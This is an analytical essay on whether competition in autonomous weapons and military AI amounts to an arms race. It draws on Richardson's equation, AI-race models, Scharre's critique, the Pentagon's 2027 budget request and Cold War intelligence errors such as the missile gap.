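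These results depend heavily on *k*. If *k* is 0.1 instead of 0.6, a 30% overestimate on both sides raises the resting level only from 11.1 to 11.5, and most of what each side builds comes from *g*. The case that fear creates the race therefore has to show both that officials exaggerate a gap and that governments react strongly to what they believe about each other.

Richardson's equation also leaves out the possibility that either side learns from its mistakes, thinks ahead or decides that the race isn't worth running. It describes quantities of weapons, and a race for a new kind of weapon may work differently.

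### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can intensify a race, even though it should ease one driven by overestimates.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its ability at random and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Its score is its ability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

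The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for two teams with enmity of one. The first column is the range of possible abilities. Dropping all precautions is worth 1 point, so the wider the range, the more ability matters relative to recklessness.

| Range of ability | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
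| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own ability takes big risks when that ability is low, but it can then win only if its rival is also weak. When everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader who is a full point ahead can take every precaution, while one who is 0.1 ahead can take only a tenth of them before the other team could gain by recklessly overtaking. Two teams are close together more often than both are weak, so disaster is more likely when abilities are public. With less enmity, this can reverse. If enmity and the range of ability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 78% when each team knows only its own ability and 67% when everything is public.

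A third competitor makes things worse in most cases, which matters when the rivals are the United States, China and Russia. In the middle row of the table, adding a third team raises the three figures to 33%, 50% and 53%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. They also find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when a race is very decisive and enmity is high. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that sees a close rival gains little by cutting corners, and a weak state can see that it is unlikely to win.

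How decisive a race seems can change as the science develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb would work, and US spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk. The same applies to a Terminator gap. An official who says that the first country to field the weapons will win the next war is claiming that the race is decisive, and listeners who believe it have more reason to hurry.

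A race in autonomous weapons may be less decisive than the races in these models. If using a technology well matters more than having it first, as Scharre argues, openness about what each side can do should lower the risk. But the models fit real drones only loosely. A faulty drone swarm would not harm every country equally, and both sides would probably field their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues do consider the case where the loser's technology can also cause the disaster, and they find that both sides then take fewer precautions.

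The models also leave out the error that the spiral argument is about. Their competitors may be uncertain about each other, but they know the true odds, so they don't systematically overestimate the threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite separate work in which a state that overestimates a rival puts too much into performance and raises the risk. The results from Armstrong and colleagues therefore don't show that governments should leave false alarms uncorrected.

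It also matters whether each side can tell that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents an economic model of competing firms in which each would rather stop if the others did, provided the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits. If the firms can't reliably observe who has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out against the others. Two governments that couldn't inspect each other's software might get stuck in the same way, even if neither exaggerated how good the other's software was.

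### When the side that is behind gives up

A state that believes it is behind doesn't always hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states sometimes stop competing, as a runner two laps down might. In their model, the response depends on whether the gap is public knowledge or a private fear.

They illustrate this with four historical cases:

- In the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind but had no reliable view of Soviet forces, and it built quickly.
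- Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, are among them.
- After Sputnik, both superpowers could see that they were close. The United States put a satellite into orbit four months later.
- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, so no race followed.

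The cases fit the model, but most have other explanations too. Countries that sign the treaty get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and they risk strong international retaliation if they build a bomb. The paper mentions both. It also argues that North Korea went ahead from a weak position because its enmity was high enough. South Africa's case is the most useful here because it is the reverse of a false alarm. Fear depends on whether people believe a weapon exists, so a real but hidden weapon causes none, while an imaginary one can start a build-up.

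Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology. China is very capable, and its relations with the United States are hostile enough that it might not wait.

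*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that competitors who fall behind develop AI less safely rather than give up. An idealised experiment can't show what a defence ministry would do, but it is a reason not to count on states giving up when they are behind.

A politician who wants money for a weapons programme does best to say that the rival is slightly ahead, or about to be, and that a determined effort would fix it. That means describing a close race, which is the most dangerous situation in the public-information models. Politicians rarely say that the country is hopelessly behind, because listeners might conclude that the money would be wasted. A state that does give up on one weapon may switch to another, as Work's offsets were supposed to do. In that case the race in autonomous weapons slows down, but the wider competition continues.

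### If the rival wants more than security

The main objection, from the deterrence model, is that the spiral argument assumes both sides want only to be safe. A rival that wants territory has reasons to arm even if neither side fears the other, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Supporters of deterrence would add that an aggressor who sees that it can't win may build less, as a laggard does in some race models, in which case a vigorous American programme would reduce the threat.

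The usual reply is that a state can be both ambitious and afraid. In Richardson's equation, such a rival has a larger *g*. Suppose one side still has a *g* of 10 and the ambitious side has 30, with the other numbers as before. With accurate estimates, the first side settles at about 44 and the ambitious one at about 56. If the first side overestimates its rival by 30%, they settle at about 63 and 68. Most of the ambitious side's weapons still come from its own aims, but its opponent's mistake increases its total by about a fifth.

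A believer in deterrence can accept those numbers and draw the opposite conclusion. The gap between the two sides has fallen from about 12 to 5, so the first side's overestimate may have helped it by making it harder to attack. Someone who worries about accidents would look instead at the total, which has risen from 100 to about 130. The equation can't settle this disagreement because it calculates only how many weapons each side ends up with, not what those weapons do.

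Jervis did not think either model was right about every rival. His 1978 article suggests that a government that can't tell which kind it faces can partly avoid the problem by building things that protect it without threatening others. Air defences around bases, decoys and spare runways would help against an aggressor and give a nervous rival little to fear. Autonomy makes this harder to do convincingly, because a rival that sees a thousand interceptor drones has to trust that nobody will load them with software for attacking trucks.

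## The case that this is not an arms race

Paul Scharre thinks that people who want to match rivals and people who blame fear are both wrong to call the competition over military AI an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he accepts that governments are competing and that the competition is dangerous, but he argues that AI is not a weapon and that governments spend far too little on it for this to be an arms race. He quotes Heather Roff, a researcher on military AI, who wrote in 2019 that the arms-race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

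Whether a government calls the competition an arms race affects what it does next. In an arms race, it can try to build more than its rival or negotiate a limit on numbers. If armies are instead competing to learn how to use a technology that everyone can buy, extra spending helps less and there is nothing obvious to limit. Katja Grace (2026) raises a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Calling the competition a race implies that going fast is good for the country that does it, which Grace doubts.

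### A technology rather than a weapon

Scharre compares AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. Michael Horowitz had made the same comparison in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He pointed out that software for tagging holiday photos does much the same job as software for sorting drone video.

A technology like that can still change which countries are powerful. Scharre notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. He expects the largest long-term gains from AI to come from the civilian economy too, so a country could fall badly behind even if its weapons were as good as its rivals'.

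Having the technology first may not help much either. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world with battleships, so they saw the carrier as a base for planes that would spot targets for those ships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare.

In the interview that 80,000 Hours published in December 2025, Scharre applied this to the United States and China. He supposed that the best American AI companies were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, and said the American military was "charitably" five years behind the best American AI, and perhaps ten. He thinks a one-year lead therefore means nothing. Suppose American forces take five years to adopt new AI and Chinese forces take three. Even if Chinese companies are a year behind, Chinese soldiers would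 be using AI as good as American companies had four years ago, while American soldiers would be using AI from five years ago.

Horowitz also explains why a gap might close without a special effort. Stealth technology was hard to copy because it came from military research and had few other uses. Private companies lead in AI, and if armies can adapt what those companies sell, military uses should spread quickly and the first army to adopt them should keep its advantage only briefly. But he also says early adopters could keep a longer lead if the most important military software has no civilian equivalent, or needs computing power that only the richest countries can afford. Autonomous weapons could be the exception, because a drone that must find a camouflaged tank while the enemy jams its radio faces a harder problem than tagging photographs.

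The larger weakness in this argument is that it is about AI in general rather than weapons. A government can count the drones it buys, even though a rival can't tell from outside which ones choose their own targets. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships although steam engines were a general-purpose technology. So the point about electricity shows that "AI arms race" is a poor phrase, but it doesn't rule out an arms race in autonomous weapons. Whether there is one depends on how fast countries are building them and why.

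### What counts as abnormal growth

Scharre takes his test from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The growth has to come from the rivalry, not domestic causes, and the rivals have to be roughly comparable in strength. Military budgets had historically grown by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% or 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but commonly look for an unusually rapid rise in spending or forces.

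Scharre's evidence is a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. The 1% figure he gave Rodriguez also came from a Bloomberg count, which was a couple of years old by then. He said the Pentagon has no good figure of its own, and that its real first priority was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, whatever its leaders said about AI.

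But Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, and Scharre's figure is a share of the budget. At 1% of the budget, AI isn't driving up total spending. If everything else grows by 5%, AI spending would have to grow about sixfold in a single year to bring total growth to 10%. For the same reason, the test would miss an arms race in anything cheap. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme set out to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, or roughly $3,000 each. A million at that price would cost 0.2% of a $1.5 trillion budget, so they may not show up in national accounts the way battleships and nuclear missiles do.

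Spending on AI itself has grown quickly. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before inflation. But Bloomberg's count for 2020 was six times the 2021 figure, so the totals depend heavily on what each source counts as AI.

### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42% more than this year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request includes $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics (supply under attack). A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). At face value, that is a fourfold increase.

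Some of the apparent increase in US drone spending is relabelling. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) gives a 24,070% rise in the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed the earlier Replicator drone programme. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all unmanned efforts for the first time, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would previously have appeared elsewhere in the budget.

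Much of the rest isn't for autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's breakdown allocates $16.9 billion to unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to institutional systems and personnel. That leaves $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", about 0.3% of the whole request. Some of the unmanned systems will presumably carry targeting software too, so the figure for autonomous weapons is probably higher, but nobody could work it out from these categories.

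Scharre's 1% figure would no longer hold if Congress approved the full request. The request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That alone is about 3% of the total. That spending would still be weak evidence for an arms race, because such infrastructure can serve payroll and maintenance as well as targeting.

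Congress has not approved it, however. The Pentagon put almost all the drone money and the AI infrastructure into a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House has passed a budget resolution that would allow $60 billion for defence by that route, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. In October the government was running on stopgap funding, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

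Senate appropriators have since offered $6.2 billion in their own bill for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That $3 billion is still 13 times what the office received in 2026. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $14 billion for the F-35 in the same bill. The Senate figures therefore support Scharre's view of priorities, although the Pentagon's figures show it is out of date.

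The table applies Wallace's 10% threshold to several of these figures. None of them is adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would lower the growth rates somewhat. The fourth row uses a forecast by Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee. He expects a final total closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

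| Spending | Growth | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI request, 2021 to 2024 | about 31% a year | Yes |
| Request for autonomous systems, 2026 to 2027 | about 300% | Yes, if Congress pays |
| Total US defence request for 2027 | 42% | Yes, if Congress pays |
| Total US defence budget for 2027, if it ends at $1 trillion | about −5% | No |
| China's announced defence budget, 2023 to 2025 | 7.2% a year | No |

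Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, and China's official figures don't show abnormal growth. Those figures probably leave out some military spending, but if the omitted share stays constant, the growth rate is the same. American growth would also have to last, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the autonomy money as a one-time allocation. By Wallace's definition, there was no arms race in total spending up to 2026, and even the full request wouldn't create one by itself.

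For autonomous systems alone, the answer is less clear. The American request passes easily, but there is no good Chinese figure to compare it with because China doesn't publish what its military spends on AI. Transformer reports a claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but it came from Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that sold AI to the Pentagon.

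The United States looks more like it is in an arms race if we count weapons instead of dollars. Hegseth wants to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. If that happens, few scholars would call it normal growth. But it would be a rapid build-up of drones, and whether those drones are autonomous weapons depends on their software.

### Other reasons to build

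Wallace's definition also excludes growth that comes from causes at home, and people who reject the arms-race label point to several.

One alternative explanation is commercial progress, which would give both armies better drones every year even without any rivalry. China's main AI plan is mostly about its economy and ageing population, according to Transformer, and its top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine. This is weak evidence about the Chinese military, which has its own plans, but it suggests that China would be developing much of the underlying technology anyway. American officials also base their drone request on what they have seen in Ukraine, which is a different reason from fear of a Chinese lead.

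Another cause is bureaucratic interest. Scharre observes that American officials trying to push AI through a slow bureaucracy may not want to call the technology immature. Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI "is fearing not having it". Officials who need money have a similar reason to mention a rival, and CEPA argues that declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric of this kind. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its spending by citing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it also complains about thin munitions stocks and slow purchasing, so even the official explanation mixes foreign and domestic causes.

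Companies also gain from talk of an arms race. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer found that Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and that Palantir, whose chief executive has also warned about China, had won contracts worth up to $10 billion. It also describes political committees using the Chinese threat to oppose AI regulation, one of which raised over $100 million. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

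Transformer itself accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say, and they may also be right. Wang, for example, told Congress that the winner would be the country that most quickly and effectively builds new technology into how it fights. Scharre makes a similar point to argue that there is no arms race. The critics have funders too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and helped pay for Scharre's 2021 article. These financial ties are not a reason to accept or reject either argument.

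*Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), by Haydn Belfield and a co-author, argues that "frothier warnings" of an "AI gap" with China were threat inflation. The United States and its allies still dominated the chip supply chain and high-impact research, and more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there after graduating. The paper also warns against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that is "poorly matched" to a country's actual security situation. The evidence is four years old and concerns AI in general, so it could all be correct even if China was ahead in some kinds of drone.

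Most of the lobbying that Transformer describes is about AGI, export controls and regulation, with military contracts as one part of it. Transformer's account helps explain why Americans hear so much about a race, but it isn't evidence that lobbying caused the Pentagon to build any particular autonomous weapon.

### Why fear turns into weapons slowly

Even a frightened government may not be able to build autonomous weapons quickly. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) groups the obstacles into eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces and the defence industry.

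He finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools have greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but in his view they haven't brought strategic success or changed how the country fights. Drones still need a lot of help from pilots. He blames decades of military dominance, which left the services with fixed habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base.

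If Steckler is right, alarm in Washington has to get through all these bottlenecks before it leads to weapons in the field. In Richardson's equation, *k*, the strength of a country's reaction to its rival, would then be small in peacetime, at least when measured by fielded weapons. That would make a runaway spiral driven by fear much less likely.

Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would remove most of the obstacles, but not all. Officials would speed up reviews and commanders would accept new tools, but factories couldn't expand overnight. American factories can't yet mass-produce autonomous drones without Chinese components, because no alternatives exist. China could therefore slow the American build-up by refusing to sell the parts, which is unusual between rivals in an arms race. The services would also have to rewrite their doctrine, training and supply arrangements,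 and Steckler warns that a war might not leave time for that.

People who want to match rivals can also cite Steckler's findings, since slow adoption makes it harder to catch up. He wants the Pentagon to act now by recruiting technical talent, investing in small specialised firms and dropping failures quickly.

The bottlenecks aren't permanent either. Hegseth has told officials to look for rules that slow adoption, and he plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 with its own powers to buy and deploy these systems. Steckler would modernise testing and oversight but keep them, because he argues that gutting these safeguards could endanger soldiers and make soldiers less willing to use the weapons.

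### Harm without an arms race

Scharre accepts that a competition can do harm without meeting Wallace's definition, which is the main reply to his argument. He thinks "security dilemma" is a much more accurate description, and the term doesn't depend on a spending threshold.

Scharre cites Glaser's point that competing in a security dilemma is sometimes rational, even when the rival will respond, and that making a rival less secure can be useful if it deters an attack. Competition becomes a problem when it leaves both sides worse off. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides then used gas, which increased soldiers' suffering without giving either army a significant advantage.

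One of Scharre's worries about AI is that armies will field systems before testing them properly. Slow bureaucracy doesn't reassure him, because a programme can take years and still skip an important step. Schedule pressure led managers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. For the same reason, he wants governments to stop claiming that there is an "AI arms race". He had already argued in CNAS (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not falling behind.

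His second worry is speed. If one side's machines react faster, the other side may feel forced to automate more, until people can no longer control the fighting or stop it. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. It would not show up in budgets. If automating the last step before firing "would take nothing", as Kendall said of the Israeli tank, two countries could both do it without spending enough to count as an arms race.

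## Were earlier weapons gaps real?

If a country can make a weapon autonomous without spending enough for anyone to notice, its rivals have to guess whether it has. American analysts had to make similar guesses about Soviet weapons in the 1950s, and the US government has since declassified many of their reports. The analysts greatly overestimated Soviet long-range bombers and missiles but underestimated other Soviet weapons. In the 1960s, they underestimated the long-range missiles too.

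In 1955 American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). By mid-1960 they put the number at about 135. The Soviets had encouraged the mistake at a 1955 air show, where they made their fleet look larger than it was. But the article attributes the error mainly to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will act as you would. The United States relied on intercontinental bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to want a large fleet too, although it had little experience of long-range bombing. By 1960 American spy planes had exposed the error, but the United States had already expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, a buildup that Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, treats as a response to the supposed gap.

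### The missile gap

The missile gap concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. American analysts had expected it to have its first ten or so ICBMs ready for use in 1960 or 1961, but now expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*). In December 1957, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* said that the programme might already be on a "crash" basis, and that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten and 500 within three years.

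The figures of 100 and 500 described what the Soviet Union could build if it tried, not what it would probably build. When the analysts repeated them the next year in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they explained in a footnote that they had picked both numbers arbitrarily to measure capacity. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have expected the Soviets to have 500 missiles by 1962.

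The CIA, the State Department and the armed services wrote these reports, called National Intelligence Estimates, together. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote, so the documents show who believed what. The table gives the agencies' estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have, or already had, in 1961. The February 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and those for August 1960 come from a later CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

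| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | Main estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "no more than a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

By October 1963 analysts had established that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at a single complex, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, so the gap was ten to one in its favour. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, wrote in his memoir that the 1961 estimate gave the figure of four, and both Belfield and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article repeat this. But the September 1961 estimate, which ended the belief in a missile gap, was still several times too high.

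The analysts had very little direct evidence. In February 1960 they based their forecast partly on a calculation of how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases. That August, after re-examining all their evidence, they could not identify a single operational launch site outside the Soviet test range. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they still sketched three possible programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, meaning that people had looked for missiles and not found them. He argued that dismissing such evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

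In June 1961 the majority still could not confirm any site away from the test range. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) explained that their figure rested largely on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgement about how much they had probably missed. The Army and Navy correctly estimated "no more than a few" launchers.

The services' estimates matched their interests. The Air Force operated America's ICBMs and long-range bombers, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the CIA had no missile program to fund, and its 1960 forecast was still nearly forty times too high. Beliefs about Soviet intentions also mattered. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence, so he projected 880 ICBMs on launchers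 by mid-1964, when the Soviet Union actually had roughly 200.

Better information then settled most of the argument. American satellites began returning film in August 1960, and some information also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, according to Gresham in Warfare History Network. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated 21 September 1961, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented. Analysts now had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they could recognise launch sites by their close resemblance to installations at the test range.

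### What the United States built anyway

The fear of a missile gap can't have started the American ICBM programme. The United States tried to launch a long-range missile in June 1957, before Sputnik and before the Gaither Report warned of the gap that November. Belfield thinks the scare brought the American build-up forward by around five years, but he gets that figure by assuming that the United States would otherwise have waited until the Soviets began theirs. The fear more likely made an existing programme larger and faster.

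The build-up also continued after the error came to light. The United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles, although Gresham reports that Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000. One reason to continue was that the September estimate only moved the expected threat to a later date. It cut the forecast for mid-1963 from 150–300 launchers to 75–125, but its authors still believed, correctly, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred within a few years. If the United States had stopped building in 1961, it would have had to start again.

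Politics helped keep the alarm going. President Eisenhower and his defence secretaries understood the nuclear balance better than many of those who warned of a gap, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. John F. Kennedy used the gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election, and Belfield says it is still unclear how far Kennedy believed in it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

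In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, made clear in a speech that Washington knew the Soviets were bluffing. According to Ellsberg, Khrushchev took it as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear bomb in history. The Soviets could not have built that bomb in nine days, so they must have started work on it before the speech. Belfield suggests that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. That link is speculative, but if it is real, publicly correcting a false belief about a weapons gap can be risky.

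### The bomb Germany didn't build

Scientists had better grounds for fearing a German atomic bomb. German researchers had been the first to split the uranium atom, and their government was trying to conquer Europe. President Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments chief and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. The Americans therefore spent all but the first eight months of their programme racing against a crash programme that Germany had already rejected.

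More than two years later, in November 1944, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. He resigned once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, Rotblat was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

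By then the project had another use, since the United States was still fighting Japan. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, 70 scientists signed a petition asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. They recalled that the project's original purpose had been defence against the Nazis, but they did not argue against finishing the bomb. The project that Americans had begun out of fear of Germany also helped the Soviet Union to test its own bomb in 1949, through Soviet spies who worked inside it.

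Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start work on the bomb. A reader who replied to his essay went further and said that, given the uncertainty, they were right to weigh how bad a Nazi monopoly would have been. The break-even calculation for matching a rival supports this, because the worse a gap would be, the less likely it has to be to justify building. The scientists' failure to reconsider once the likelihood of a Nazi monopoly had fallen close to zero is much harder to defend.

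### Biological weapons

Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. Partly for that reason, Belfield writes, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

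The programme also had causes at home. In a reply to readers, Belfield describes a Soviet complex of officials, soldiers and factories that had a stake in the programme's growth and the influence to protect it. That stake gave people in the complex good reason to believe the worst about the Americans. The treaty provided for no inspections that might have corrected this belief, and some changed their minds only when they toured former American weapons sites in 1991.

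For most of two decades, Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, while the Soviet Union feared an American one that didn't exist. The West suspected that the Soviets were cheating, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. But it didn't grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

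### When the estimates were too low

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, thought the missile gap had given people a false idea of how intelligence goes wrong. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he tested the common claim that the United States "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-range forecasts that American defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971, each with a low and a high figure, and compared them with what the Soviets deployed.

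| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high figure reached the true number only nine times out of 51. These percentages also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the totals include missiles that the Soviets had already deployed or begun to install. Wohlstetter found that the Soviets later added about three times as many new ICBMs as the midpoints implied.

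In April 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. Between October 1966 and October 1967 the Soviets increased their ICBM launchers from 340 to 720. In 1963 analysts had projected at most 700 for mid-1969. By October 1972 the count was 1,527, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972).

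The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. Many concern the same few years and the same missiles, so one wrong assumption could make a dozen of them wrong. Some of the misses were also small. The February 1962 forecast for mid-1967 was 350 to 650 Soviet ICBMs. The actual number, 570, was within that range, but the forecast counts as an underestimate because its midpoint was 500. But small misses can't explain an average of 67%, and Wohlstetter found no sign that the forecasters learned from their errors as information improved.

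He also pointed out that the missile gap concerned only ICBMs, and that during the same years the United States greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles the Soviets were aiming at Europe. Declassified estimates support this. In August 1960, analysts expected about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles in mid-1963. By October 1963, they had found about 675 launch positions, including some for a newer missile with a longer range. Their main ICBM forecast for mid-1963 had been 400, but the Soviets had between 105 and 120 that October. The analysts' combined forecast was fairly close to the actual total, but they had badly misjudged the split between ICBMs and shorter-range missiles.

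Wohlstetter called this habit of attributing American ideas to the Soviets ethnocentrism, and it is much the same fault as mirror-imaging. In the 1950s American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach America, assumed that Soviet planners did too, and so overestimated how many the Soviets would build. In the 1960s many American strategists believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter anyone, and they expected the Soviets to stop at about that number, which was an underestimate.

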